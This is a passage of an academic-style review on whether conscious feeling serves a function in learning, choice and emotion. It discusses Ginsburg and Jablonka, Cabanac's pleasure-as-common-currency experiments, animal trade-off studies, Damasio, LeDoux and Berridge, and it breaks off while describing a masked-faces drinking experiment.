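Ginsburg and Jablonka adapted their method from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who studied the origin of life. Gánti listed eight features that most scientists would accept as enough for minimal life, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. He then looked for a single ability that would require all eight, and chose the ability to produce descendants that vary in an open-ended way. Ginsburg and Jablonka made a similar list for consciousness. It includes perceiving objects as unified wholes, evaluating them flexibly, integrating information over time and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires everything on the list and is therefore a marker of consciousness.

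Unlimited associative learning could be a reliable sign of experience even if experience contributed nothing to it, because the same organisation of the brain could produce both. An animal can also feel without learning in this way. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that newborn babies feel hunger before they show any unlimited associative learning, because they are born with the kind of brain that evolved to support it. An adult can also feel her knee jerk, although the reflex would work without the feeling.

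Jablonka and Ginsburg nevertheless say that if this learning marks consciousness, its benefits are among the functions of consciousness. That conclusion also requires their claim that the processes behind the learning *constitute* experience, so that whatever those processes do, experience does. They compare consciousness with life, which is nothing more than chemical processes working together. Many philosophers doubt that experience is like life in this respect. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge some gap between what they describe and phenomenal consciousness, but think their description is as close as biology can get.

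Jablonka and Ginsburg also respond to people who would set a different requirement for consciousness. Walter Veit and Louis Irwin would require only an ability to evaluate things through feeling, with some sense of self. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that such evaluation needs the other abilities too. Nicholas Humphrey would require more. He would say that unlimited associative learning may show "cognitive consciousness", in which information is widely available within the brain, but that phenomenal consciousness evolved later and in fewer animals. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that this kind of learning already requires the sense of self that is central to his theory. But if Humphrey is right, an animal could have all the abilities of the bird in the example without feeling anything.

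Much of this theory concerns experience of any kind, but parts of it are about pleasure and pain. Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest that animals find exploration pleasant in itself because the knowledge it brings is often useful later. This pleasure would encourage them to learn about things that bring no immediate reward. They also think that learning increased suffering. An animal that can learn the early signs of danger will often be frightened by false alarms, and they suggest that active forgetting evolved partly to limit this. These are plausible accounts of why an animal would need to be motivated to explore and why it would benefit from forgetting. But a program could also give itself a bonus for visiting somewhere new, so the theory still has to explain why the motivation would be felt.

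Jablonka and Ginsburg predict that masking a stimulus will prevent unlimited associative learning about it but leave simpler learning intact, and they expect the same in blindsight. If trace conditioning requires awareness, as some eyeblink experiments suggest, that would fit their theory. But these tests concern awareness of the stimulus, so they could support a role for phenomenal consciousness in learning without showing that rewards have to feel good.

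In their 2025 paper, Jablonka and Ginsburg extend the argument to evolution. Young giant prickly stick insects look like the ants in whose nests they hatch, and the adults look like crumpled leaves. Such detailed disguises could evolve only if the ants and predators could perceive several features together and notice a poor imitation. Jablonka and Ginsburg call this "mental selection" because they think conscious perceptions and desires guide the animals' choices. Another of their examples is the peahen's choice of a mate. The disguises are good evidence that the ants and predators can make fine distinctions, but they are evidence of feeling only if making such distinctions requires it, which is disputed.

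### Does simple instrumental learning need feeling?

These theories differ on learning a single action for a reward, such as pressing a button for money. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that limited forms of associative learning do not require consciousness. Kolodny and colleagues accept that a system could learn from rewards without feeling. They propose that pain has a separate function, which is to regulate competition between plans.

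Hedonic interface theory is harder to classify because two descriptions of it seem to conflict. Moncoucy and colleagues say that it excludes all instrumental learning from the functions of consciousness, whereas *Animal emotion* describes emotion as part of goal-directed learning, which is one kind of instrumental learning. The descriptions may be partly compatible. A rat could learn that a lever brings sugar without feeling anything, but then need to feel something to find out what sugar is worth to it when it is thirsty. Under either description, the theory does not require feeling for habits.

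Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishments produce, and thinks they update the value of actions in any true instrumental learning. This definition does not by itself imply that the animal feels these states. It can also be hard to tell whether an animal's learning is instrumental. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which young chicks could get food only by walking away from it. Most failed, apparently because they could not overcome their tendency to approach food. A chick that learned to walk *towards* food might have seemed to understand what its action achieved when it was only making a Pavlovian response.

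Moncoucy and colleagues think that even simple instrumental learning depends on conscious experience, at least in humans. The evidence is that people failed to learn which masked symbols brought rewards, although they only had to tell the symbols apart by shape. As Fitch and colleagues observe, this view gives experience a larger role in learning than Jablonka and Ginsburg's theory does. That theory predicts that people can still learn something this simple when the symbols are masked, so the failure counts against it, unless the masks left too weak a signal to learn from.

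Moncoucy and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that people have to feel rewards to make full use of them in complicated or lengthy behaviour, which the masking experiments did not test. It would help to find out whether people were acting from habit or pursuing a goal. Someone who goes on pressing a button for a snack that she no longer wants is probably acting from habit. Dickinson and Balleine's theory allows that rewards she never felt could have trained that habit, but if Moncoucy and colleagues are right, such rewards probably could not have done so.

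## Are options compared by how they feel?

A rat may learn what a food is worth by tasting it, but if the food is somewhere cold, the rat must still somehow weigh the meal against the cold to decide whether to fetch it. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, argued that animals and people make such decisions by adding up how good and bad everything feels.

### Many needs and one body

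The physiologist Cabanac started from the fact that needs compete. A hungry antelope can't graze in the open and hide from a lion at the same time. The biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly had argued that the brain can rank such needs only if it measures them all on one scale, which they called a common currency. Cabanac added that this scale is pleasure, with displeasure counting as negative. If all this is right, an animal resolves a conflict between needs by doing whatever gives it the greatest total pleasure.

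Pleasure is a plausible basis for comparing options because the pleasantness of a stimulus depends on what the body needs at the time. Cabanac named this effect alliesthesia. People with a low body temperature report that moderate heat on the skin is pleasant and cold is unpleasant, and people with a high one report the opposite. A flavour that is pleasant when someone is hungry becomes neutral or unpleasant once they are full. An animal that seeks pleasure will therefore tend to do what is good for it, without knowing anything about its temperature or blood sugar.

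Suppose a rat has plain food in a warm nest, and there is tastier food at the end of a freezing tunnel. Let the plain food be worth 2 units of pleasure, the tasty food 9, the warmth 1 and the cold −4. Staying gives 2 + 1 = 3 and going gives 9 − 4 = 5, so the rat goes. It would not go into the cold for its own sake, but it accepts the cold for the sake of the food. In general, if a and A are the values of the plain and the tasty food, and b and B are the values of the cold and the warmth, the rat goes when

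A + b > a + B.

If the tunnel gets colder and b falls to −8, going is worth only 1 and the rat stays in its nest. It also stays if the food in the tunnel is worth 6 instead of 9, since 6 − 4 is less than 3. The formula can also explain short meals. If the cold gets one unit worse every minute, going and staying are equally good after two minutes, and soon afterwards the rat should run home.

### Playing a game in a cooling room

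Cabanac tested the theory on people, because they can rate their pleasure in one session and make a choice in another. In one experiment, 12 people played a video game for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another session, they stayed in a room while the temperature fell from 25°C to 7°C over an hour, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature was. Finally, they played the game in the cooling room and could leave whenever they liked. Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when their earlier ratings of the game and the temperature added up to zero.

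The predictions ranged from about five minutes to more than an hour, and they had a correlation of 0.977 with the times people actually stayed. The line that best fitted the results was

actual time = 0.993 × predicted time + 5.3 minutes,

so someone whose ratings predicted 30 minutes would stay for about 35. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when people left.

This result is impressive because the predictions came from people's own ratings, without a separate estimate of how much cold an hour of gaming is worth. But there were only 12 people, and a high correlation is easier to get when predictions vary this widely. It is also unclear why everyone seemed to stay about five minutes longer than predicted. Cabanac suggests that they needed the time to make up their minds. Alternatively, the game may have made the cold less unpleasant, as pleasant music can do for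 pain. In that case the two feelings would influence each other, and their separate ratings would not simply add up.

Cabanac and his colleagues got similar results when both sensations came from the body. People in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a cold chamber, and could choose the slope while the experimenters set the temperature, or the reverse. One person chose a slope of 23.5% when the temperature was 10°C, and a temperature of 26°C when the treadmill was level. Both choices fell in the range where that person's separate ratings of the exercise and the temperature added up to something pleasant. In other experiments, people earned money for as long as they could stand the cold or a painful contraction of the thighs. They held out longer for higher pay, and the relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the pay added about the same amount of time.

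The freezing tunnel is close to a real experiment. Cabanac and Kenneth Johnson let rats eat for two hours a day in a warm shelter. Once a week, the rats could run 16 metres through a maze, in moving air at −15°C, to reach a very tasty food. Although they had as much ordinary food as they wanted at home, they repeatedly ran into the cold for short meals and hurried back. They ate up to half of that day's food there, and some got frostbite on their ears and tails. When the food in the maze was less tasty, they went only once or twice.

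The rats could not rate their pleasure, and Cabanac measures pleasure in animals by what they choose. He therefore can't also use pleasure as independent evidence of why they chose as they did. Rats may also want a food more than they enjoy it, and the experiment would show only how much they wanted it.

The human ratings avoid this circularity, but they don't show that feelings caused the choices. The brain might unconsciously evaluate the game and the cold, then use that evaluation to produce both the ratings and the decision to leave. The ratings would then predict the decision just as well. Cabanac calls the adding up "hardly conscious", so even on his theory, people may feel the pleasure of the game and the discomfort of the cold but not the process that combines them.

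### A value or a command?

Whether unfelt pleasure could help people compare options depends partly on what valence is. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) agrees that valence guides intuitive choices, which people make without reasoning in words. Someone deciding between two dinners may imagine each, respond to it with some amount of positive or negative valence, and choose the one that gets the better response. In his view, valence represents how good or bad a thing is, much as a visual experience might represent how long a line is without putting a number on it.

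The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward think that valence is a command. A pleasant experience has the content "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!", where "me" refers to the experience itself. Commands can be more or less urgent, so the brain could also use them to compare options. The theory has a simple explanation of why pleasure and pain motivate people, because a command is an instruction to act. Carruthers thinks valence motivates people less directly, by influencing their decisions or drawing their attention. He does not think this difference gives either theory much of an advantage.

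The two theories differ about what a chooser compares. If valence represents value, the rat in the tunnel compares tasty food with cold air, whereas if valence is a command about experience, the rat compares ways of changing how it feels. Carruthers points out that if valence also underlies all decisions, the command theory implies that people act only to get or avoid experiences. A father who runs into the road after his child would be trying to end his own fear. Many people would find that hard to believe, though some philosophers have accepted it.

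A defender of the command theory could say that fear is about the danger instead, and commands us to get away from it. Carruthers replies that this confuses valence with an urge to act. When a hiker meets a bear, her brain's appraisal of the bear causes both an urge to run and an unpleasant feeling, and neither has to cause the other. He also argues that the command theory is at best incomplete. Valence helps an animal choose because it carries information about what is good or bad for the animal, and on most accounts of representation that is enough for it to represent value, even if it also issues commands.

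If this is right, the hiker might not need the feeling to start moving away from the bear, but it might still matter when the hiker decides whether to take that path tomorrow. On either theory, though, valence could guide a choice without being felt.

### Choosing over a lifetime

Veit (2022), in *Towards a Comparative Study of Animal Consciousness*, argues that consciousness evolved because animals face trade-offs. He proposes that its function is to let an animal respond to "pathological complexity", his term for the computational difficulty of choosing between competing actions throughout life so as to survive and reproduce. In his account, animals may at first have felt only that things were going well or badly, which pushed them towards one action or another. Later they attached these feelings to particular things, and so could compare them. Experiences of colour or sound came later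 still, because they helped animals tell apart the things they were evaluating.

Veit uses animals' ways of life to predict what they might feel. Sea slugs have soft bodies that heal extremely well, and some can survive shedding their body from the neck down. A slug can benefit greatly from staying wary until a wound has closed, so lasting pain or fear might be useful to it. An insect often can't repair its hard body, so guarding an injured leg would do it little good. This would help explain why some insects carry on as normal after an injury, but it leaves open whether they feel hunger or thirst.

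These are good reasons for a slug to be cautious for longer than an insect, but not yet reasons for the caution to feel like anything. After an injury, neurons in a spinal cord can also stay more excitable for a long time, apparently without feeling. Every organism has to make trade-offs, including those that almost nobody thinks are conscious. To defend his thesis, Veit has to show that feeling is an especially efficient way to choose between actions, which the difficulty of choosing doesn't show by itself.

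### When hermit crabs leave their shells

Hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens by living in empty snail shells, and they rarely leave a shell unless they have another to move into. In 2009 Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave electric shocks to crabs inside their shells. Some crabs were in a type of shell the species prefers, and others were in a less preferred type. The shocks came two seconds apart, each slightly stronger than the last.

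Elwood reports in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) that the crabs withdrew into the shell or made a movement like a shrug at the same voltage in both kinds of shell. He thinks the movement was probably a reflex. But the shell did affect when the crabs got out. His *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (2025) gives an average of 17.7 volts for crabs in preferred shells and 14.99 volts for the others, so the crabs behaved as if they would accept a stronger shock to keep a good shell.

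In a later experiment, Elwood and Appel gave crabs ten shocks of 8 volts each. Fewer crabs left their shells, but again more left the less preferred kind. The experimenters then offered a new shell to the crabs that had stayed. These crabs approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, probed it less with their claws and were more likely to move in. Some of these differences remained when the experimenters waited a day before offering the shell. A reflex would have ended long before then, so the shocks must have changed something more lasting, such as how much the crabs valued their old shells.

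Crabs also take predators into account. Only 41% left their shells during shocks when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95% with no added smell. According to Elwood, the smell changed how many crabs left but not the voltage at which they left, although Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, write that crabs need a higher voltage to leave when they smell a predator. A concentrated smell of a harmless animal also made crabs less likely to leave, so they may partly have been reacting to any strong smell.

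In all these cases the crabs left during the shocks. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (Barr and Elwood, 2024), shore crabs had to decide before a shock came. Shore crabs hide from bright light, but some of them got a shock each time they entered a dark shelter. The shocked crabs became less likely to go in if the shocks were strong and the light outside was dim. To decide this in advance, they must have remembered the earlier shocks.

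### A worm that makes the same kind of choice

The nematode worm *C. elegans* also accepts harm for food, although it has only 302 neurons. Experimenters place it on one side of a barrier of copper or concentrated fructose, both of which can damage it, and put diacetyl, a chemical that smells of food, on the other side. The worm is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or it has not eaten for a few hours.

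Researchers know in some detail how the worm does this. One pair of neurons responds to diacetyl and promotes moving forward, and another pair responds to fructose and promotes turning back. In the simplest cases, the two signals meet in a single neuron, which in effect computes

forward drive = w₁ × smell − w₂ × barrier.

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the connection strengths. As an invented example, suppose the smell is 6, the fructose barrier is 8 and both weights are 1. The drive is 6 − 8 = −2, and the worm turns back. In a well-fed worm, a chemical signal from other neurons strengthens the response to fructose. Hunger suppresses that signal, which might reduce w₂ to 0.5. The drive is then 6 − 4 = 2, and the worm crosses.

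This calculation has the same form as the one for the rat in the tunnel, and nothing in it has to be pleasant or unpleasant. An animal can therefore behave exactly as Cabanac's formula predicts without feeling anything. The circuit explains the worm's choices without reference to feeling, so those choices give little reason to think that the worm feels, though Brown and Birch accept that nobody can rule this out.

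### What makes one trade-off better evidence than another

Brown and Birch conclude that researchers should look at how an animal makes a trade-off, not only whether it makes one. Some trade-offs don't require an animal to compare options. A parasitic wasp that lays its eggs in caterpillars has to decide when to leave one patch of them for another. Some species seem to leave with a probability that depends on how many caterpillars they have met there. Evolution has produced a rule that works well on average, and the wasp only has to follow it.

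The worm balances one signal against another, but it seems to respond only to the chemicals that reach it. Diacetyl attracts it because the smell usually comes from food, but there is no sign that the worm represents the food itself. It also has few responses, mostly moving forward, turning or reversing. A hermit crab can judge a shell's size, weight, fit and colour by sight, touch or memory, and can apply this knowledge to unfamiliar kinds of shell. Brown and Birch think the crab probably represents the shell as an object in the world and weighs the shell's overall quality against the shock.

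A similar case has been made for bumblebees. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bees choose between feeders that differed in temperature and in the sweetness of the sugar water. When the sugar was equally sweet, almost all the bees avoided the unpleasantly hot feeders. When the hot feeders had much sweeter sugar, most bees put up with the heat. The bees had to choose where to land before they could taste the sugar or feel the heat, so they were relying on what they had learned. They made similar choices in a follow-up test with empty feeders, though only ten bees took part.

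The crabs and bees do more than the worm, but it is harder to say why that should make them more likely to feel. Brown and Birch admit that brains integrate much information unconsciously, for example when they control posture. A robot could also map its surroundings, store a score for every feeder and choose the best one. The evidence refutes the view that insects are reflex machines, but a sceptic can accept all of it and still doubt that bees feel anything.

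The rat in the tunnel could be choosing in several ways. It might feel drawn to the food and repelled by the cold at once, and act on the stronger feeling. The attraction and repulsion might compete before the rat is conscious of either, so that it feels only the winner. Or it might run from habit, trained by pleasure and pain on earlier trips. Feeling contributes to the choice in each of these cases, as it does when a person consciously considers how two options would feel. But an unfelt reward signal could also have trained the habit, hunger could dampen the response to cold as it dampens the worm's response to fructose, or the rat could follow an inherited rule like the wasp's. Brown and Birch think several of these mechanisms may work together in one animal.

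They suggest that experiments could distinguish some of them by measuring changes in how much reward an animal needs to accept pain. If present pain captures attention more than remembered pain does, a bee should need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose that feeder from memory. That result would tell us something about the mechanism, but it wouldn't settle whether feeling is involved, because an unfelt signal of present heat could also be stronger than an unfelt memory of it. People also don't always follow this pattern, since some prefer a stronger pain now to the dread of a weaker one later.

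### When pain gets in the way

Being in pain often makes people worse at deciding how much the pain matters, though it should help them if pain is a drawback they take into account when choosing. Brown and Birch imagine a choice about whether to have a risky medical procedure. Someone who knows about the problem only from a scan can probably weigh the risks more calmly than someone it is hurting. In experiments, pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at noticing whether a letter on a screen matches the one they saw two letters earlier. People in pain also take more risks, care more about immediate rewards, and give too much weight to stopping the present pain over avoiding future pain.

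So pain does not seem to give people a value that they can calmly compare with others. It might still help an animal choose in a cruder way. Brown and Birch suggest that as the cold in the tunnel gets worse, it might take over the rat's attention until the rat stops thinking about food and runs home. The colder the tunnel, the sooner this would happen, so the rat's meals would get shorter, just as they would if it carefully compared its options. An animal that can't reason about its options could make good trade-offs in this way.

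Feeling would still have a role, but a different one from the role Cabanac gave it, because the rat would never add the pleasure of the food to the displeasure of the cold. The video game experiment fits this idea too. People left a few minutes after the ratings cancelled out, as they would if cold took over their attention only once it was somewhat more unpleasant than the game was pleasant.

### Does choice need a common scale?

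The experiments also leave open whether a brain must put everything on one scale to choose. An animal could have fixed priorities, such as fleeing from any predator, then drinking if it is thirsty, and eating only if neither applies. It could always choose without measuring fear and thirst in the same units. But fixed priorities would not explain the smoother trade-offs that Cabanac and his colleague Márta Balaskó found in thirsty rats that had to go through a cold tunnel to drink. Brown and Birch describe how the rats drank a little more with every increase in temperature or sweetness. The researchers could use this pattern to predict how much the rats would drink at combinations the animals had not yet encountered.

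*Representations of Value in the Brain* mentions another reason economists have to expect a common scale, which is that choices can be inconsistent without one. Suppose an animal can eat at three places. A scores 9 for taste and 2 for warmth, B scores 6 and 5, and C scores 3 and 8. The animal always goes where the food is tastier, unless that place is more than 4 points colder. It picks A over B and B over C, because the tastier place is only 3 points colder each time. But it picks C over A, because A is 6 points colder. No single scale could put A above B, B above C and C above A.

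An animal with this rule could go round in circles, but it may seldom meet the three places in an order that causes this. *C. elegans* makes inconsistent choices between odours because the same few neurons detect several of them. Brown and Birch note that all animals break the rules of rational choice in some situations. Natural selection can keep a method of choosing that is good enough. An observer can always describe a perfectly consistent animal's choices with a single scale, but that does not show that the animal's brain contains one.

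In *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* (2009), the philosopher David Spurrett criticises the argument that options must be on a common scale before they can compete at all. He later observed, in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (2014), that theorists who agree that there is a currency disagree strikingly about what it measures. But in *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), a draft paper, he argues that representing the expected values of actions can be very useful to an animal under certain conditions. These positions are compatible, because evolution could favour a common scale even if choice does not strictly require one.

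Edmund Rolls accepts that the brain values different rewards on a common scale, but he rejects the idea that it converts them into a common currency. If a rat's brain converted food and warmth into units of general reward, it might register that 5 units were available but not whether to eat or to curl up. It needs to keep track of the particular reward in order to get it. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes a brain imaging study by Rolls and colleagues in which a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand both activated the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. The activity covered the same range for both, so the brain could compare them while still representing them as different rewards. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* adds that a particular reward loses value as an animal gets more of it. A rat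 that has had enough of one food can therefore still want another.

Carruthers also prefers to speak of a common scale, because largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence. Cabanac could accept this change without losing much, since a rat could still compare how pleasant food and warmth are even if they were pleasant in different ways.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disagree more deeply in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, which challenges the idea that any neurons or brain regions are specialized for representing value. Many neurons are more active when a person or animal faces something it values, but that could be because valuable things also attract attention or prompt action. They also argue that the economic concept of value makes its basis in the brain hard to identify. Economists infer value from choices, so brain activity that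 accompanies choices need not represent a value that caused them.

Much of the evidence for a common scale is of this kind. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews studies in which the same brain areas responded to how much people valued money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, activity in part of these areas tracked how much people would pay to look at an attractive face. We would expect these findings if there were a common scale, but the activity might not cause the choices. Experiments that interfere with the brain are rarer. One is reported in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. Other areas could still do the comparing, so this result is evidence only against one location for the scale.

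Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown, who reviewed the brain studies in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that there is any universal scale. They think people compare options only in relation to a particular goal or state, which supplies what they call a covering value. Cabanac quotes a question from 1894 about how anyone could compare the pleasure of cheese and beer with that of a good *Hamlet*. On Walasek and Brown's view, someone might get one answer when comparing them as ways to relax after work and another when comparing them as ways to impress a visitor. Pleasure could be one covering value among several. It might then settle whether to leave a cold room but have less influence on whether to take a job.

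### Weighing without feeling

Even if the brain does use a common scale, the values on it might not be felt. Carruthers argues that some valence must be unconscious. Unconscious processes help to decide which stimuli get our attention, favouring those that are good or bad for us. If someone notices a spider because it seems bad, the badness must have had its effect before she was conscious of the spider. This argument works only if the badness draws her attention. She might instead notice the spider because it is sudden or unexpected, and Brown and Birch report that researchers still disagree about how much valence itself contributes to such effects.

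Experiments on people give some support to unfelt valuation. In 2009 Maël Lebreton and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at faces, houses and paintings. People rated how pleasant some pictures were, and for others they estimated the age of what they saw. Activity in a group of areas that includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, reflected how much people liked the pictures, even while they were estimating ages. The brain therefore seems to evaluate things even when people don't intend to. But the people saw the pictures clearly, and someone judging the age of a beautiful painting may well enjoy it, so the study doesn't show that valuation happens without feeling.

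In 2007, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tried to remove people's awareness of the reward at stake. People saw a picture of a pound or a penny and then squeezed a handle, and the harder they squeezed, the more of that money they earned. Some pictures appeared so briefly between masking images that people could not say which coin they had seen. They still squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies. Squeezing is tiring, so this was a small trade-off between effort and money, and it seems to have depended on a value they were not aware of.

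It is puzzling that masked coins affected effort in the earlier study when masked symbols did not trigger even well-practised choices in more recent experiments by Skora and colleagues. Coins may be a special case because people have known their value for most of their lives. An unseen picture may also more easily increase someone's effort at a task she is already doing than affect which of two actions she chooses. Or people in the earlier study may have glimpsed more of the coins than they reported.

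The 2007 experiment also hid only the coin, not any feeling it caused, so people may have felt slightly more eager after an unseen pound without knowing why. They were fully conscious of the effort. To show that people can compare options without feeling, an experimenter would need them to weigh two unlike things, such as a sweet taste and a cold draught, while neither felt pleasant or unpleasant. Brown and Birch could not tell whether anyone had studied whether consciousness helps with trade-offs. They point out that researchers still have no reliable way to separate felt from unfelt affect.

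## Do emotions have to be felt to change behaviour?

A driver who swerves to miss a child may start to feel afraid only once the car has stopped. In 1884 the psychologist William James argued that the body usually reacts first, and that the emotion is our feeling of its reaction. If so, the feeling comes too late to cause the swerve, though it could still make the driver go slowly for the rest of the journey.

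### What fear, disgust and low mood do

Paul and colleagues describe an emotion as a set of loosely linked changes in feeling, in attention and thought, in readiness to act, in expression and in the body. All of these except the feeling make up the emotional response, and each part may have its own function. In fear, a faster heartbeat and faster breathing bring more oxygen to the muscles for running. Widened eyes may help an animal spot a threat at the edge of its view. Attention turns to possible dangers, and the animal gets ready to freeze or flee.

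Disgust protects an animal from poison and infection. Gaping pushes bad food out of the mouth, nausea stops the meal, and the animal may avoid that food afterwards. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has proposed that low mood, which works more slowly, stops people from putting effort into goals they are unlikely to reach. Low mood also tends to make people expect the worst, which could be useful where things keep going wrong.

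Fear and anger are both unpleasant and energising, but they prepare the body for different actions, which could explain why fear tends to lead to flight and anger to attack. This preparation might cause these behaviours whether or not the animal feels anything.

An emotional response and the feeling that usually accompanies it can occur separately. Paul and colleagues report that electrically stimulating part of the anterior cingulate cortex made people with epilepsy laugh, but only half of them felt any amusement. People with developmental psychopathy sometimes show the opposite pattern, reporting fear with little sign of it in their bodies or behaviour. A patient in a vegetative state reacted to stimulation with what looked like rage, screaming and clenching their teeth while their blood pressure rose. Because this patient could not say whether they felt rage, the case is weaker evidence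 of expression without feeling than the laughter is.

### Feelings as guides

The neurologist Antonio Damasio uses "emotion" for the bodily response and "feeling" for the experience of it. In his somatic marker hypothesis, when someone considers an option that once turned out badly, her body repeats part of its earlier response, such as a tightening of the stomach. This response steers her away from the option before she has thought through the consequences.

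His best evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who can often reason well but make disastrous decisions. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had people choose cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but occasional large penalties produced a net loss of $250 for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and produced a net gain of $250 for every ten. Healthy players came to prefer the second pair, while the patients kept returning to the first. In 1997 the researchers reported that healthy players, unlike the patients, began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, when they could not yet say what was wrong with it.

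This suggests that an emotional response helps people choose, but it doesn't clearly show that they have to feel it. If players chose well before they had even a hunch, the response may have guided them unconsciously. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later asked more precise questions and found that players usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well. If so, the players might not have needed the bodily response at all. Damasio and his colleagues allow that somatic markers can work with or without awareness. Damasio thinks that feeling an emotion extends its influence, because the person can then remember it and plan around it.

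The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that fear, rage and several other emotions arise beneath the cortex, in old brain structures that all mammals share, and that activity there is enough for the animal to feel them. Electrical stimulation of these structures can make an animal attack or flee in an organised way. Animals will also work to turn some of this stimulation on and some of it off. Panksepp argued that they would have no reason to do so if the stimulation only moved their muscles.

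The animals' efforts to get or avoid the stimulation show that it acts as a reward or punishment, but not that they feel it. Panksepp could point to people who report emotions when surgeons stimulate similar brain areas, though these people also have a working cortex.

### Defence without felt fear

Joseph LeDoux, who spent decades studying how rats learn to freeze at a tone that predicts a shock, came to the opposite conclusion. He thinks the circuits that detect threats and organise defence work unconsciously. In his view, people feel afraid when the cortex combines signals from these circuits with memories and the knowledge that they themselves are in danger. He prefers not to call the rats' freezing "fear" because the word implies a feeling.

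LeDoux's best argument comes from the effects of drugs. Zhang and Winkielman (2026) report in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* that drugs which reduce the feeling of fear often leave basic defensive reactions intact, while drugs that suppress the reactions have little effect on the feeling. If the feeling produced the reactions, the two should usually weaken together. LeDoux thinks this is also one reason drugs that make rats less timid have often helped anxious patients less than hoped.

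Studies of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps to organise defence, support the same conclusion. Zhang and Winkielman describe an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the amygdala changed the heart rate, breathing or sweating of eight people, only one of whom reported fear. A patient known as S.M., who has no amygdala, behaves fearlessly in many situations that frighten other people, but she can feel panic. So amygdala activity seems to be neither enough to produce felt fear nor necessary for all of it. But Paul and colleagues cite other patients who did feel afraid during stimulation. They also report that epileptic seizures tend to cause fear when they involve the cingulate and prefrontal cortex as well as the amygdala, but not when they involve the amygdala alone.

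But a racing heart is only a small part of what frightened people do. These findings show that a defensive response can begin without felt fear, but they are little help in judging whether someone would move house after a burglary if she felt nothing. Panksepp could also reply that people report only feelings that reach the cortex, so someone might feel a crude fear and be unable to describe it. This dispute, like the old one about brainless frogs, is hard to settle because the two sides disagree about what a missing report means.

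### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that the brain processes behind wanting something and enjoying it can operate separately, although people usually assume that they want things because they enjoy them. "Wanting", in his sense, is the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts on an animal, and "liking" is the animal's reaction to the reward once it has it. He puts both words in quotation marks because either process may be unconscious.

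Becker, Bräscher and colleagues, in *The role of hedonics in the Human Affectome*, review the evidence on wanting and liking. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for rewards, and drugs that act on dopamine in parts of the nucleus accumbens increase wanting without affecting liking. In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson reported that rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in this part of the brain still licked their lips at sugar but no longer fed themselves. Liking depends more on opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, acting in small "hedonic hot spots". Damage to one of these, in the ventral pallidum, can make a rat react to sugar with disgust.

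If wanting controls approach behaviour, pleasure need not be the immediate cause of that behaviour. A smoker may reach for a cigarette that she neither expects to enjoy nor enjoys. But the wanting may have been learned through earlier pleasure, so the experiments do not rule out a role for pleasure in learning.

The reactions that Berridge uses to measure liking can occur without most of the brain. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied decerebrate rats, whose brainstems they had disconnected from everything above. When they put sugar solution in the rats' mouths, the rats made rhythmic tongue movements and swallowed. When they gave them bitter quinine, the rats gaped and let it run out. The rats never looked for food, so the experimenters had to feed them by tube. A few years earlier, Jacob Steiner had put drops of sweet and bitter liquid in the mouths of newborn babies, including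 a few born without a cerebral cortex. The babies without a cortex also relaxed and sucked at the sweet taste and grimaced at the bitter one.

Grill and Norgren's rats accepted sugar when they were hungry and rejected it when they were full, so the brainstem can take account of one of the body's needs. But unlike normal rats, they did not learn to reject a taste that was repeatedly followed by illness. Disgust therefore seems to need only the brainstem to make a rat expel bitter food, but more of the brain to teach it to avoid a particular food. Even this learning may not require the animal to feel ill, because Paul and colleagues cite experiments in which rats acquired food aversions under anaesthesia.

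Whether the decerebrate rats and the babies enjoyed the sugar depends on where in the brain feeling arises. Berridge and his colleagues suggest that liking becomes conscious only when older brain structures interact with the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker disagrees. He spent time with children born with almost no cortex, saw them smile and laugh at familiar people and events, and argued that the upper brainstem can support feeling by itself. We cannot tell who is right from facial expressions alone, so to find out whether liking can be unconscious, it helps to study people who can say what they feel.

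### A hidden smile and a cold drink

In *What is an unconscious emotion*, Berridge and Winkielman (2003) argued that a person can have a positive or negative reaction strong enough to change her behaviour and still feel nothing, even if she pays attention to her feelings. This goes further than saying she is unaware of what caused the reaction. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tested the claim with 39 students in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*.

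The students rated how thirsty they were and then had to say whether faces on a screen were male or female. These faces had neutral expressions, but just before each one another face appeared for 16 milliseconds. After eight hidden faces, all of them happy, all neutral or all angry, the students rated their mood and got a jug of lemon-lime drink, in one order or the other. They could pour and drink as much as they liked. From the results, the researchers estimated how much people would drink at different levels of thirst:

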